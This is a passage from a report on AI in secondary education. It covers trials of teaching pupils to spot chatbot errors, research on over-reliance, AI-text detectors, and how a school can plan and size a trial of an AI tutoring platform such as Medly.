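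Greater confidence is not necessarily a good sign. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* (Neuroscience News) describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

#### A short text in Estonia

The Estonian experiment was also a small randomised trial of AI literacy. Before the puzzles, 19 of the pupils spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its typical errors and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a brief general introduction. The scores below are calculated from Puppart and Aru's figures for how often pupils accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice.

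| Group | Wrong solutions rejected (hits) | Right solutions rejected (false alarms) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 44% | 19% | 25 points |
| Text on how ChatGPT works and fails | 51% | 37% | 14 points |

The small rise in hits could easily be due to chance, but the larger rise in false alarms is less likely to be. Pupils who read the longer text said they had learned how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they were, if anything, worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit from a handout, but it gives no reason to expect one.

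Telling adults to be sceptical has had a similar result. In two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, people classified images with advice from an AI system that became less reliable over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318, the German research centre where the two researchers work.

#### A workshop with practice in France

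Pupils who practised judging chatbot answers did better. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The workshop covered how language models work and why they fail. Pupils also worked in small groups on tasks unrelated to the later test. For each task, they predicted whether a ready-made request to a chatbot would get a good answer. They then sent the request, judged the reply, and either improved the request or asked a follow-up question.

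Two days later, 116 pupils, of whom 76 had attended and 40 had not, worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested request. Half of these left out important details and so tended to produce poor answers, but the pupils did not know this.

| Measure | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested request when it was vague | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a vague request | 59% | 28% |
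| Average mark for their own final answers (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils' judgements of whether a reply was correct also depended more on the quality of the request than other pupils' judgements did, which suggests that they were better at telling good replies from bad. They used the well-written requests nearly as often as the other pupils did, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Their answers to a questionnaire about AI hardly changed, so a school that had evaluated the workshop by survey would have concluded that it achieved very little. Neither that questionnaire nor one about their thinking habits predicted which pupils would do well.

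The researchers could not assign pupils at random because the school timetable determined which classes attended. Twenty-seven pupils went to the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been weaker or less keen than those who took it. The difference in marks was about 0.3 SD, on a test taken two days after the workshop with AI available. The trial therefore shows that pupils used a chatbot better in the short term, not that they learned more science. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources or noticing when a chatbot is merely agreeing with them.

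#### Finding planted errors

The French results suggest that pupils need practice with real answers, both good and bad. Teachers often start with an obvious failure. Fortune (2026) describes a training session in South Carolina where an AI tool drew a world map that labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth". This quickly shows that AI can be wrong, but a pupil who expects errors to look ridiculous may miss a plausible one. *What if AI Gets it Wrong?* (Bennett and Royce, 2026), written for science teachers, concentrates on explanations, graphs and models that look right but break a scientific assumption.

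Ozturk and colleagues ran workshops in which pupils built chatbots. The software sometimes rewrote a chatbot's replies to be fluent but false, without telling the pupil who had built the chatbot. Pupils could ask a second model to check a reply, or they could compare two models' answers. The study examined how young people think about trust, but did not test whether they became better at finding errors.

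A teacher can do something similar on paper. Pupils get several AI answers on a topic they have just studied, some correct and some with one planted error each, and have to flag and correct the errors. The class then goes through the right answers so that nobody remembers a false one.

### A procedure for checking

The following routine has four steps, which address the different reasons pupils accept errors. Nobody has tested the whole sequence in a school. The example uses the chatbot's account of Lexington and a pupil whose class has already read a page about the battle.

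1. **Answer first.** Before opening the chatbot, the pupil writes down what happened and how sure they are: "Someone fired and the British killed eight Americans. I don't know who fired first."
2. **Compare.** The pupil asks the question without typing in their own answer, then marks what the chatbot's reply adds or contradicts. The reply adds that a British soldier fired first and that two or three British soldiers died.
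3. **Trace one claim to a source.** The pupil picks the claim that matters most, here who fired first, and looks for it in a textbook or on a museum's website. It turns out that witnesses on each side blamed the other.
4. **Explain the difference.** The pupil writes: "The chatbot says a British soldier fired first, but the witnesses disagree, so I can't use this as evidence that Britain started the war."

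Pupils who answer a question before asking a chatbot have something to compare its reply with, and if they keep their answer out of the chat, the chatbot can't adjust its reply to match. The best evidence for answering first comes from adults. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the system made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the advice. People liked these versions less, so pupils may need persuading.

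Evidence for the third step comes from American high schools. Sam Wineburg and colleagues tested six lessons in which pupils learned to leave an unfamiliar web page and search for what others said about it, as professional fact-checkers do. These pupils became better at judging online sources than pupils in similar classes without the lessons. The study came out in 2022, before ChatGPT, but pupils need the same skill to judge the pages a chatbot links to. They also have to open the link and find the sentence that supports the claim.

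Brookings (2026), an American research institute, advises parents to have children confirm AI information with at least three other reliable sources before using it. This is sensible for a claim on which a whole project depends. But an ordinary chatbot reply may contain ten claims, and a pupil who has to look up 30 sources for one homework question will soon stop checking. Checking one well-chosen claim per reply is a more realistic routine. In mathematics, pupils can instead put the answer back into the question, which would show them that there cannot have been 17.1 adults at the school play.

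Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is a poor substitute for checking a source. Models sometimes abandon a correct answer when the user expresses doubt. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* also reports the opposite problem, in which a chatbot went back to the same error after students had corrected it. Pupils should not routinely rely on a second chatbot for the check either, because it may repeat the first one's mistake. MIT Media Lab warns that quick answers from AI fact-checkers may weaken people's ability to judge for themselves.

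### What happens as errors become rarer

The Estonian pupils saw an error in every second solution, but a good school tool makes far fewer. In the UK trial of a supervised tutor, reviewers found an error in only about one in 720 drafted messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes one case in which the tutor asked a pupil to explain why the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the human supervisor changed the 2 to a 3. At a rate of one error in 720 messages, a pupil who received 20 messages a week would meet one error in about 36 weeks, or roughly once a school year.

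People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Nobody has run the same experiment with pupils and chatbots, but a pupil who has read 500 correct answers in a row will probably not read the next one very critically.

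Even a pupil who stays alert gets less from checking when wrong answers are rare. In the class test, the pupil who flagged 75% of the wrong answers and 25% of the correct ones was right on 6 of 9 flags. If that pupil reads 1,000 answers with the same skill, and only 20 are wrong, the pupil will flag 15 wrong answers and 245 correct ones. Only about one flag in 17 will be right, and the other 16 will lead to a search that confirms what the chatbot wrote. A pupil could reasonably conclude from this that checking is a waste of time.

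Pupils can save effort by focusing their checks on claims that are more likely to be wrong or would matter more if they were. They can usually accept an explanation of photosynthesis that matches the textbook. Quotations, claims about local history or recent events, and any claim an essay depends on are worth looking up. Praise for the pupil's own work is also worth checking, because the German voice tutor missed many errors.

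Teachers can also keep pupils checking by planting errors for them to find. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to real luggage scans, so that staff find something often enough to keep looking. A school could set a short test of this kind every few weeks and count both the errors pupils catch and the correct statements they wrongly flag. If pupils catch fewer errors from one test to the next, they have stopped looking. If they wrongly flag more correct statements instead, the lessons have made them suspicious of everything, as the handout in Estonia may have done.

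## Spotting and reducing over-reliance

Over-reliance means letting AI do steps that the pupil needs to practise, or being unable to do those steps without it. How often a pupil uses AI does not reliably show either problem. Even a pupil who checks every AI answer carefully can learn little, because checking a finished solution gives less practice than working one out.

### Heavy use and over-reliance

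Two invented 14-year-olds show the difference between frequent use and over-reliance. Nadia does her maths homework every evening, then asks a chatbot to mark it and give her three more problems of the kind she got wrong. She averages 80% in supervised tests. Owen uses AI only three times a term, each time to write an English essay that he hands in as his own.

The share of practice that a pupil hands over to AI matters more than the hours spent using it. Owen looks like a light user, but if his class writes four essays a term, he has handed over three-quarters of his practice in building an argument. Nadia is a heavy user whose test marks show no sign of over-reliance. Her teacher should still check how she does on new topics, because a good average may partly reflect skills she learned before she had a chatbot.

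The German policy paper *KI in der Bildung* (Fütterer, Steinhäuser and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes de-skilling, which is losing a skill, from skill-skipping, which is never acquiring it. Owen risks skill-skipping, which is harder to notice than de-skilling because he has no earlier essays of his own to compare with. Skill-skipping is probably the more common risk in schools, since most of what secondary pupils study is new to them.

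### Why easy work misleads pupils

People judge how well they have learned something partly by how easy it feels at the time. In 2006, the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had some students read a passage four times, while others read it once and then tried to recall it three times. A week later the first group remembered 40% of it and the second 61%, although the first group had expected to remember more.

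Reading an AI solution is a lot like rereading. Every line makes sense, so pupils assume they could have written it. AI also keeps them from getting stuck, which is how they would have found out what they did not know. This may be why the Turkish pupils who practised with a chatbot did not notice that they had learned less.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research on university programming students. Those who used AI finished faster and felt more confident, but had trouble explaining their solutions or fixing them when the AI's suggestions failed.

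AI feedback does not reliably help pupils judge the quality of their own writing. *Self-assessment accuracy in the age of artificial intelligence* found that, on average, the chatbot's comments did not improve this skill in the German essay-feedback trial described earlier.

### What happens when the help stops

*Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on withdrawing AI help. It studied 1,625 university students as AI prompted them to improve their feedback on one another's work. When the researchers removed the prompts, students struggled to write comments of the same quality, according to the University of Virginia's *Impact of AI Assistance on Student Agency*. Strategies for monitoring their own work partly made up for the loss, but combining them with AI was no better than AI alone. Students do not always follow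 such prompts, however. In another study, *AI assistance in peer feedback provision*, only 9% of the AI's suggestions led to a revision.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with American adults recruited online. One group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model had already been given each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

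| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group and comparison group) | Skipped without AI (AI group and comparison group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% (could be chance) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first result exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were weak at fractions could reach three by copying from the AI, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The second experiment excluded people based on a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

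In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people in the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who ignored the AI solved 89%. The comparison group, who never had the AI, solved 77%. Ignoring the AI could not have taught people fractions, so those who ignored it were probably better or keener from the start, in ways that three easy questions beforehand did not detect. Similar differences may explain part of the low score among those who asked for answers, so these scores alone don't show that hints are safe and answers are harmful.

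Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up sooner. Instant answers may lead people to expect problems to take less time, so that ordinary effort feels excessive. People who never work alone also don't find out what they can do. The experiments tested neither explanation, and some people may have been annoyed to lose a useful tool midway through a task that paid the same either way. Each session lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately, so the results do not show lasting damage.

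#### Three months of chess

A longer experiment suggests that over-reliance can grow as people get used to a tool. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes how researchers randomly divided more than 200 chess-club members into two groups for three months of training. Everyone got automatic tips at important moments in their games, but one group could also ask for help at any time, including being told the best next move.

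Members who could ask for the best move improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those who could not, and the gap was still there weeks after training ended. Those who could ask did so sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking every three or four moves. They knew this was bad for them, and one said that it "won't win me games against humans later on". Strong players also asked too often, and players who loved chess were only somewhat more restrained.

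Both groups had AI, so the experiment does not show whether the automatic tips were better than ordinary practice. Chess software is also much narrower than a chatbot. But these players understood the risk and their use still grew, which is a serious problem for any school that plans to warn pupils and then trust them to limit themselves.

Students do not always do worse when AI is withdrawn. The undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes' trial were still ahead a week after using AI. They had also enjoyed learning more with it, whereas many chess players with help on demand enjoyed their training less. The undergraduates used AI for only one session, so they had little time to form a habit. But even short use can weaken memory. In *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests*, Dolan (2026) describes an experiment in which university students who studied new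 material with ChatGPT remembered less of it weeks later.

### Less planning and self-checking

Good learners plan their work, notice when they have stopped understanding, and check the result. Psychologists call this self-regulated learning. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call the habit of leaving these jobs to AI "metacognitive laziness". They had 117 university students revise an essay with ChatGPT, a human expert, a checklist tool or no help. The students who used ChatGPT improved their essays most but did not learn significantly more about the topic than the others.

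In *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2026) finds the concept sharp but argues that short, single tasks designed by researchers cannot show laziness or the loss of a skill, and that only studies following people over time could. He is right that a student who skips the planning in one experiment may plan well when the work matters. The chess experiment comes closer to such a study, but it measured chess skill and requests for help, not planning in general.

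Other research suggests that AI can support self-regulation. *Phase-Specific Effects of AI in Self-Regulated Learning*, a meta-analysis of 35 studies, estimates an average improvement of 0.51 SD from AI interventions. These interventions differ from an ordinary chatbot on a pupil's phone, and the average may suffer from the same biases as the meta-analyses discussed earlier. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students’ Higher-Order Thinking* reports a benefit to higher-order thinking of 0.86 SD for students with strong self-regulation and 0.28 SD for those with weak self-regulation. If that difference is real, the pupils who most need help benefit less from AI than their peers.

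#### The survey of 299 university students

Between April and June 2025, Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities about their trust in AI, their routine use of it and their own thinking habits. Students who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported weaker thinking habits. A student whose use was one standard deviation above average would typically rate their reflection 0.66 standard deviations below average, their critical thinking 0.41 below and their need to understand the material 0.21 below. Experience with AI did not make students less prone to this pattern, and those most confident with computers were more prone to it.

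Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a cycle in which AI use weakens thinking habits and weaker habits lead to more AI use. The survey results are equally consistent with other explanations. Students who never liked to reflect may have taken to AI most eagerly, or a heavy workload could both increase AI use and leave less time to think. A single survey cannot separate these explanations because it does not show which came first.

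Survey answers are pupils' opinions of themselves. A student who rarely reflects may be a poor judge of how much they reflect, and in the French workshop study by Clerc and colleagues, questionnaire answers did not predict which pupils did well. A school can use a survey to learn what pupils believe about themselves and which groups deserve a closer look. To learn whether AI is changing pupils, the school would have to test the same pupils at least twice and compare those who started at the same level.

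News reports often miss this distinction. Petrova (2026), in *How the use of artificial intelligence harms college students’ ability to learn*, writes that students who copy AI answers without checking them "experience declines" in their ability to learn independently. The study measured students only once, so it could not show a decline. It did link unreflective copying to weaker confidence and motivation, which supports the distinction between Nadia and Owen.

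### Signs a teacher can watch

Teachers can look for four signs of over-reliance in ordinary schoolwork. Each also has innocent explanations.

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Homework takes less time while its marks rise | The pupil has mastered the method, in which case test marks should rise too |
| Homework marks are far above marks for supervised work | Exam nerves, slow reading, or help from a parent |
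| Prompts ask only for answers | The pupil did the work first and is checking it |
| The pupil cannot explain their own work | Shyness, or too long a delay before the teacher asked |

The Chinese panel study linked the first two signs, when they appear together, to homework outsourcing. Teachers can see the third sign only on a school platform that shows them the conversations, and not seeing it there means little if the pupil also has ChatGPT on a phone. The third sign is also common. In a German school project described in a policy paper by Fütterer and colleagues, pupils mostly ended the conversation after a single answer.

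Teachers can interpret pupils' prompts more easily if they ask pupils what kind of help they want before a chat starts. In *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), 106 German pupils in grade 9 chose from eight goals before a mathematics chat, such as an explanation of a concept, the solution, or a hint without the answer. If a pupil chooses a hint and then asks for the solution three times, the teacher can discuss that mismatch with them.

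### From a class table to a decision

In this invented example, a maths teacher compares the first and last months of a term. The homework platform records marks and minutes spent, and each test figure is the average of two supervised tests.

| Pupil | Homework mark | Minutes per homework | Test mark | Gap between homework and test now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class average | 71 → 74 | 48 → 45 | 62 → 61 | 13 |
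| Nadia | 80 → 84 | 50 → 47 | 77 → 80 | 4 |
| Marcus | 66 → 91 | 52 → 21 | 63 → 49 | 42 |
| Ines | 92 → 93 | 22 → 20 | 51 → 50 | 43 |
| Femi | 61 → 85 | 55 → 23 | 60 → 57 | 28 |
| Grace | 72 → 73 | 46 → 45 | 70 → 53 | 20 |

The teacher decides to look into any gap of 28 points or more, which is at least 15 points wider than the class average. Marcus, Ines and Femi all have gaps this wide. The teacher would have missed Ines by checking only for changes, because her homework was already quick and nearly perfect when the term began. Nadia uses AI every day, but her gap is well below 28 points.

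The rule needs a wide margin because test marks are noisy. A pupil who can do 60% of such questions will score outside the range of about 49% to 71% on one 20-question test in three. Averaging two tests reduces the noise but doesn't remove it, so the teacher treats a flag as a reason to find out more.

The next day, each flagged pupil gets four questions from their own homework with the numbers changed. They work without AI or a time limit, and the teacher asks them to explain one step. Marcus and Ines each solve one question, and neither can say why the bracket expands as it does. Femi solves all four and explains every line.

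Femi does his homework on paper at a lunchtime club, where a teacher helps him. He then types his answers into the platform, which records only the typing. English is his second language, so he reads word problems slowly and leaves the last few test questions blank. He needs more reading time in tests, and restricting his AI use would not help him.

Marcus and Ines start their homework in a supervised room for three weeks and then take another four-question check. If they solve at least three, they go back to working at home. The teacher does not have to prove that the pupils used AI, because they need the same practice whether a chatbot or a sibling did their homework. Grace was not flagged, but her test marks fell by 17 points while her homework marks stayed the same, so the teacher talks to her as well.

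### AI-text detectors

Detectors are programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text, usually from patterns in its wording. The best are now quite accurate on unedited text. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best of several commercial detectors made almost no errors on longer passages, while an older open-source detector did far worse. Turnitin, whose software many schools use, has said that it wrongly flags under 1% of documents and misses about 15% of AI text.

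Even at these rates, a teacher cannot tell how likely a flag is to be wrong, because that depends on how many essays AI wrote, which the teacher does not know. Suppose a class of 30 writes 18 essays each in a year, or 540 in total, and the detector has Turnitin's error rates. If AI wrote 100 of the essays, the detector would flag 85 of them and about four that pupils wrote themselves, so about one flag in 20 would be wrong. If AI wrote only ten, the detector would flag eight or nine of them and about five that pupils wrote themselves, so more than a third of flags would be wrong.

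Detectors' error rates also depend on who wrote the text and whether it was later reworded. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by people writing English as a second language, but hardly any by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Newer detectors may be fairer, but a school should see results for pupils like its own before relying on one. Rewording can hide AI text from detectors, and many teenagers who get answers from AI already reword them.

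Even when a detector correctly flags AI use in an essay, the teacher learns little about over-reliance. The teacher cannot tell from the flag whether the pupil had AI polish a sound argument or had no argument at all, and detectors are no use for mathematics. The teacher would learn more by questioning the pupil about the essay for five minutes.

### Comparing the responses

The costs below are for a class of 30.

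| Response | Strength of the evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short unaided tests | Strong for remembering material, little on AI | About ten minutes of lesson time a week |
| Oral questioning | Little as a remedy for over-reliance | 90 minutes at three minutes each, or 15 minutes a week for five pupils |
| Support that fades | Good for worked examples, thin for AI | A platform with adjustable help, and planning time |
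| Help only after an attempt | Mixed | The same platform, and extra support for pupils who cannot start |
| Training in self-regulation | A recent school trial, with resistance from pupils | Lesson time and teacher training |
| Bans | Weak, and hard to enforce at home | Little money, but pupils lose useful help |

Short unaided tests are the best starting point for most schools. They provide the comparison for the class table, and recalling material also strengthens memory, as Roediger and Karpicke found with students. The questions should resemble the homework, but one or two should require pupils to choose a method. Pupils can mark one another's answers. Knowing that a test is coming also gives them a reason to do the homework themselves.

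Oral questioning is a better way to check whether a pupil understands their essay or project, which a short test may not show. A teacher who questions five pupils a week can cover a class of 30 in six weeks. Nervous pupils and those still learning English may answer badly even when they understand the work, so they should be allowed to point to a line or write their explanation down.

#### Fading and delaying help

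Fading support means giving a lot of help at first and gradually removing it. Alexander Renkl, Robert Atkinson and colleagues found in 2002 that learners benefited when each worked example left out one more step than the last, until the learners were solving whole problems themselves. A teacher could do the same with an AI tutor by allowing a hint on every line in the first week, one hint per problem in the second and none in the third.

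Evidence from schools suggests that the pace of withdrawing AI help should vary between pupils. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports a five-week physics experiment in which 121 high school pupils had to use a system that recommended help. Low achievers who got AI hints improved by 0.67 SD. High achievers did not improve significantly, and their self-regulated learning fell by 0.48 SD. The subgroups were small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but there is little reason to keep giving hints to a pupil who no longer needs them.

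The tutor with guardrails that Bastani and colleagues tested avoided the chatbot's harm, which seems to support giving help only after an attempt. Hamsa Bastani, who also worked on the chess experiment, suggests a 30-second wait before a hint or a limit on hints per session. But a delay alone may not help. 190 Research Blog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes an experiment in which 334 university students prepared for an economics exam. Some had an AI tutor from the start, some got it only after reading the textbook for ten minutes, and some never had it. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD overall, and students with immediate access did better than those who had to wait.

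This result does not rule out requiring pupils to attempt a problem before they get help, because the students spent the ten minutes reading. It does suggest that teachers should base help on what a pupil has written, not on how much time has passed. The tutor helped most when students knew little at the start but were good at managing their own study. Pupils who cannot manage their own study may need a person nearby more than a timer.

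#### Training pupils to manage their own learning

Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in a randomised trial with school pupils, reported in *Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support*. As pupils worked, the AI gave them individual feedback on how they were thinking, motivating themselves and monitoring their progress, which teachers rarely have time to do for every pupil. But Tim Fütterer, who led the trial, later wrote in a policy paper with other colleagues that many pupils did not want to use AI for strategies that took effort and expected it to give them the solutions.

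This resistance limits what training can achieve by itself. Pupils prompted by an AI coach to explain their plan can still get the answer from a chatbot, and the chess players show that understanding the risk is not enough. Training will probably work better if the task also requires the behaviour being taught. For example, pupils could have to write a plan before using the AI, choose the kind of help they want, and solve one problem without it at the end. The teacher can model this by working through a problem aloud, including what to do when stuck.

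#### Bans and changes to homework

A ban works best where a teacher can enforce it, such as during a test or the first 20 minutes of a writing lesson. At home it depends on pupils' cooperation, and those most tempted to have AI do their homework have the most reason to ignore it. A total ban would also stop Nadia's extra practice and take hints away from weaker pupils who might benefit. A temporary one could still make sense if a class has stopped trying problems unaided and the school can supervise the practice instead.

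Making homework count for less of the grade is a cheaper way to discourage over-reliance. Suppose Marcus has AI do his homework and gets 90% for it, but gets 50% in supervised tests. His overall grade is 66% if homework counts for 40% of it, but 54% if homework counts for 10%. Some conscientious pupils who do badly in tests will lose marks too, so supervised work should include projects and drafts written in class as well as timed papers.

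Teachers can also have pupils do the hardest work in class. Pupils can read a chapter or watch an explanation at home, then attempt the problems in the lesson, where the teacher can see who is stuck. This takes lesson time away from explanation, and some pupils will arrive unprepared. A smaller change is to start the homework in class, so that every pupil has done the first problem alone before going home.

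## Testing an AI platform in a school or school system

A few supervised questions can show a teacher whether one pupil relies too much on AI, but judging whether a platform has helped a whole year group requires an estimate of how those pupils would have done without it. According to Stanford SCALE, American schools are buying AI tools very quickly, with little independent evidence about long-term learning and almost no means of checking whether the tools work. A school can run its own small trial if it plans it before pupils get their logins.

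### Planning a trial

A hypothetical school with 240 pupils aged 13 and 14, in eight classes, must decide by June whether to pay for a guided AI tutor in science. The supplier promises better "critical thinking", which is too vague to test, so the head of science picks one specific skill: judging whether the data from an experiment support a conclusion.

The school then chooses what to compare the tutor with. If the comparison group had only its usual lessons, the tutor group's extra practice could explain a gain, as in the Nigerian trial. This school already owns a bank of practice questions with worked answers, so one group spends half an hour a week with the tutor while the other spends the same time on those questions, covering the same topics.

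All the pupils take a written test without AI before they are assigned to groups, because pupils who already know they have missed out on the AI tutor may not try as hard. A colleague who doesn't teach them then uses random numbers from a spreadsheet to put half of each class in the tutor group. If teachers chose, they might pick the pupils they expected to benefit. The school tells parents about the trial and promises the other pupils the tutor later if it works.

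During the term, the school records how many questions each pupil attempts with the tutor, whether pupils use it in lessons or at home, and when the supplier changes the underlying model. It also asks the comparison group what they used, since some will have used ChatGPT anyway.

These records help explain the result, but every pupil is still counted in the group they were randomly assigned to. If half the tutor group never log in and the other half gain 0.4 SD, the group's average gain is 0.2 SD. That is roughly what the school would get if it bought the tutor and pupils used it in the same way. Leaving out the pupils who never logged in would compare the keener pupils in one group with all the pupils in the other.

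Both groups take a second unaided test as soon as the work ends and a third six weeks later. The third test includes a kind of problem that nobody practised. The supplier does not write the questions, and the markers do not know which pupils had the tutor.

Before the first session, the school writes down how it will use the results of the test after six weeks to decide whether to buy the tutor. If the tutor group is ahead by 0.2 SD or more, the school will buy it. If the lead is 0.05 SD or less, it will not. If the lead is in between, the school will repeat the trial with next year's pupils and combine the results. If more than a fifth of pupils miss the last test, it will treat the trial as inconclusive.

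Without a rule like this, a school that hopes to find a benefit will probably find one. If a tutor has no effect and the school makes 12 independent comparisons of different tests and groups of pupils, there is about a one in four chance that at least one will look like a clear benefit.

### How many pupils a trial needs

Test scores vary so much that two groups of pupils will rarely have the same average, even if both were taught in the same way. A trial needs enough pupils for a real effect to stand out from this chance variation. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the effect is real, the trial has four chances in five of detecting it. To detect an effect of 0.2 SD,

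pupils per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking chance for an effect to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pupils.

The formula assumes that pupils' scores are independent, which is not true when a trial assigns whole classes. Pupils in a class share a teacher, a timetable and often a similar starting level. If an unusually good teacher is in the AI group, the scores of 30 pupils rise together, and testing more pupils from the same class does not correct for this.

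The within-class correlation measures how alike classmates are. A value of 0.15 means that 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes. With classes of 30, the number of pupils must be multiplied by

1 + (30 − 1) × 0.15 = 5.35

Each group then needs 392 × 5.35, or about 2,100 pupils, in 70 classes of 30. A class of 30 gives about as much information as five or six independent pupils. This is why the Sierra Leone trial had such a wide margin of error with 1,763 pupils, who were in only 48 classes. The number of classes matters far more than their size, since halving the class size to 15 would only raise the number of classes needed per group from 70 to 81.

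A trial needs far fewer pupils if the analysis adjusts for an earlier test score. Much of the variation in pupils' final scores comes from differences that existed before the trial, and the analysis can remove the part that the earlier score predicts. If the earlier and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, the earlier score accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in final scores, so the trial needs only 51% as many pupils for the same precision.

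| Correlation with the earlier test | Pupils per group, if assigned one by one | Classes of 30 per group, if assigned whole |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier test | 392 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 294 | 53 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 36 |

The last column assumes that the earlier test predicts differences between classes and differences between pupils equally well. It often predicts differences between classes better, especially where schools group pupils by attainment, and the trial then needs fewer classes.

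### What one school can find out

No single school has 72 classes in a year group. If the invented school gave the tutor to four of its eight classes, the margin of error would be about 0.5 SD, even with a good earlier test, so the school could not tell a useful tutor from a harmful one. It instead assigns pupils individually within each class, which cuts the margin to about 0.18 SD. Its threshold of 0.2 SD is just outside that margin, so chance alone would seldom lead it to buy a tutor that has no effect. But a tutor with a true effect of exactly 0.2 SD would reach the threshold only half the time, which is one reason to repeat the trial when the result is in between.

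When pupils are assigned individually, those with the tutor may share it with friends, and teachers may start using its explanations with the whole class. This makes the groups more alike and the effect look smaller, so the platform should block access for the comparison group.

A school can also let every pupil use the tutor for one topic and ordinary materials for another, choosing at random which topic gets the tutor. The English reading trial used this design for its two history passages. The design works for testing knowledge of separate topics, but not a general skill such as judging evidence, because pupils apply what they learned with the tutor to the other topic.

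A school with 60 pupils can learn whether they log in to the platform, finish the work and can solve the same problems on their own afterwards. To measure a modest effect of the platform, the school needs to combine its results with those of other schools.

### The Medly trials

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) describes pooled trials of Medly in English secondary schools. Medly is an AI tutoring platform for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. It gives pupils practice in writing extended answers, marks them against the exam board's criteria and adjusts the difficulty.

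Teachers ran 39 small trials with pupils aged about 13 to 15. Each pupil revised one topic their class had already covered: photosynthesis and respiration in biology, electrolysis in chemistry, or atomic structure in physics. After a first test, software assigned each pupil to Medly or to a comparison group and blocked the comparison group from the relevant Medly content. For four weeks, the Medly group had one set activity a week, lasting about 30 minutes. The comparison group had 30 minutes a week to revise the same topic with anything except Medly. Some of them used other online platforms, so the trials did not compare using technology with using none.

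The final test had five new questions, worth 35 marks. After adjustment for the first test, the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks and the comparison group 11.39.

| Subject | Pupils who took the final test | Effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 312 | +0.31 SD | 0.11 to 0.51 |
| Chemistry | 217 | +0.32 SD | 0.06 to 0.58 |
| Biology | 115 | +0.52 SD | 0.19 to 0.84 |
| All three | 644 | +0.33 SD | 0.18 to 0.48 |

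Chance could explain the larger figure for biology. Assigning pupils individually made the overall result much more precise. If all of each teacher's pupils had been in the same group, and the within-class correlation was 0.15, the range would have been about 0.05 to 0.6 SD.

Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 31% missed the last one (33% of the comparison group and 28% of the Medly group). At the comparison group's rate, the Medly group would have lost about 25 more pupils. Removing its 25 highest scorers would still leave an effect of about 0.18 SD, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that the two groups otherwise lost similar pupils. Dropout alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though it could have made the effect look considerably larger than it was.

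The choice of comparison group is a more serious weakness. Medly pupils had a set task each week and got their answers marked, while the others had to decide what to revise. Some of the gain may have come from that structure, and a weekly worksheet with a mark scheme would have been a stricter comparison. The test marking may also have favoured Medly pupils. An AI system marked the tests, and class teachers could change the marks and may have known which pupils had used Medly.

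Pupils in the trials did better on exam questions about a topic they had just revised. The trials did not test them again later or on other topics, so the results are not enough to show that their analytical skills improved.

Harrison and colleagues found that disadvantaged pupils, identified by eligibility for free school meals, gained 0.28 SD, while other pupils gained 0.35 SD. They found no clear difference between the groups, but the plausible range for disadvantaged pupils ran from −0.04 to 0.59 SD, so the trials could easily have missed an important difference.

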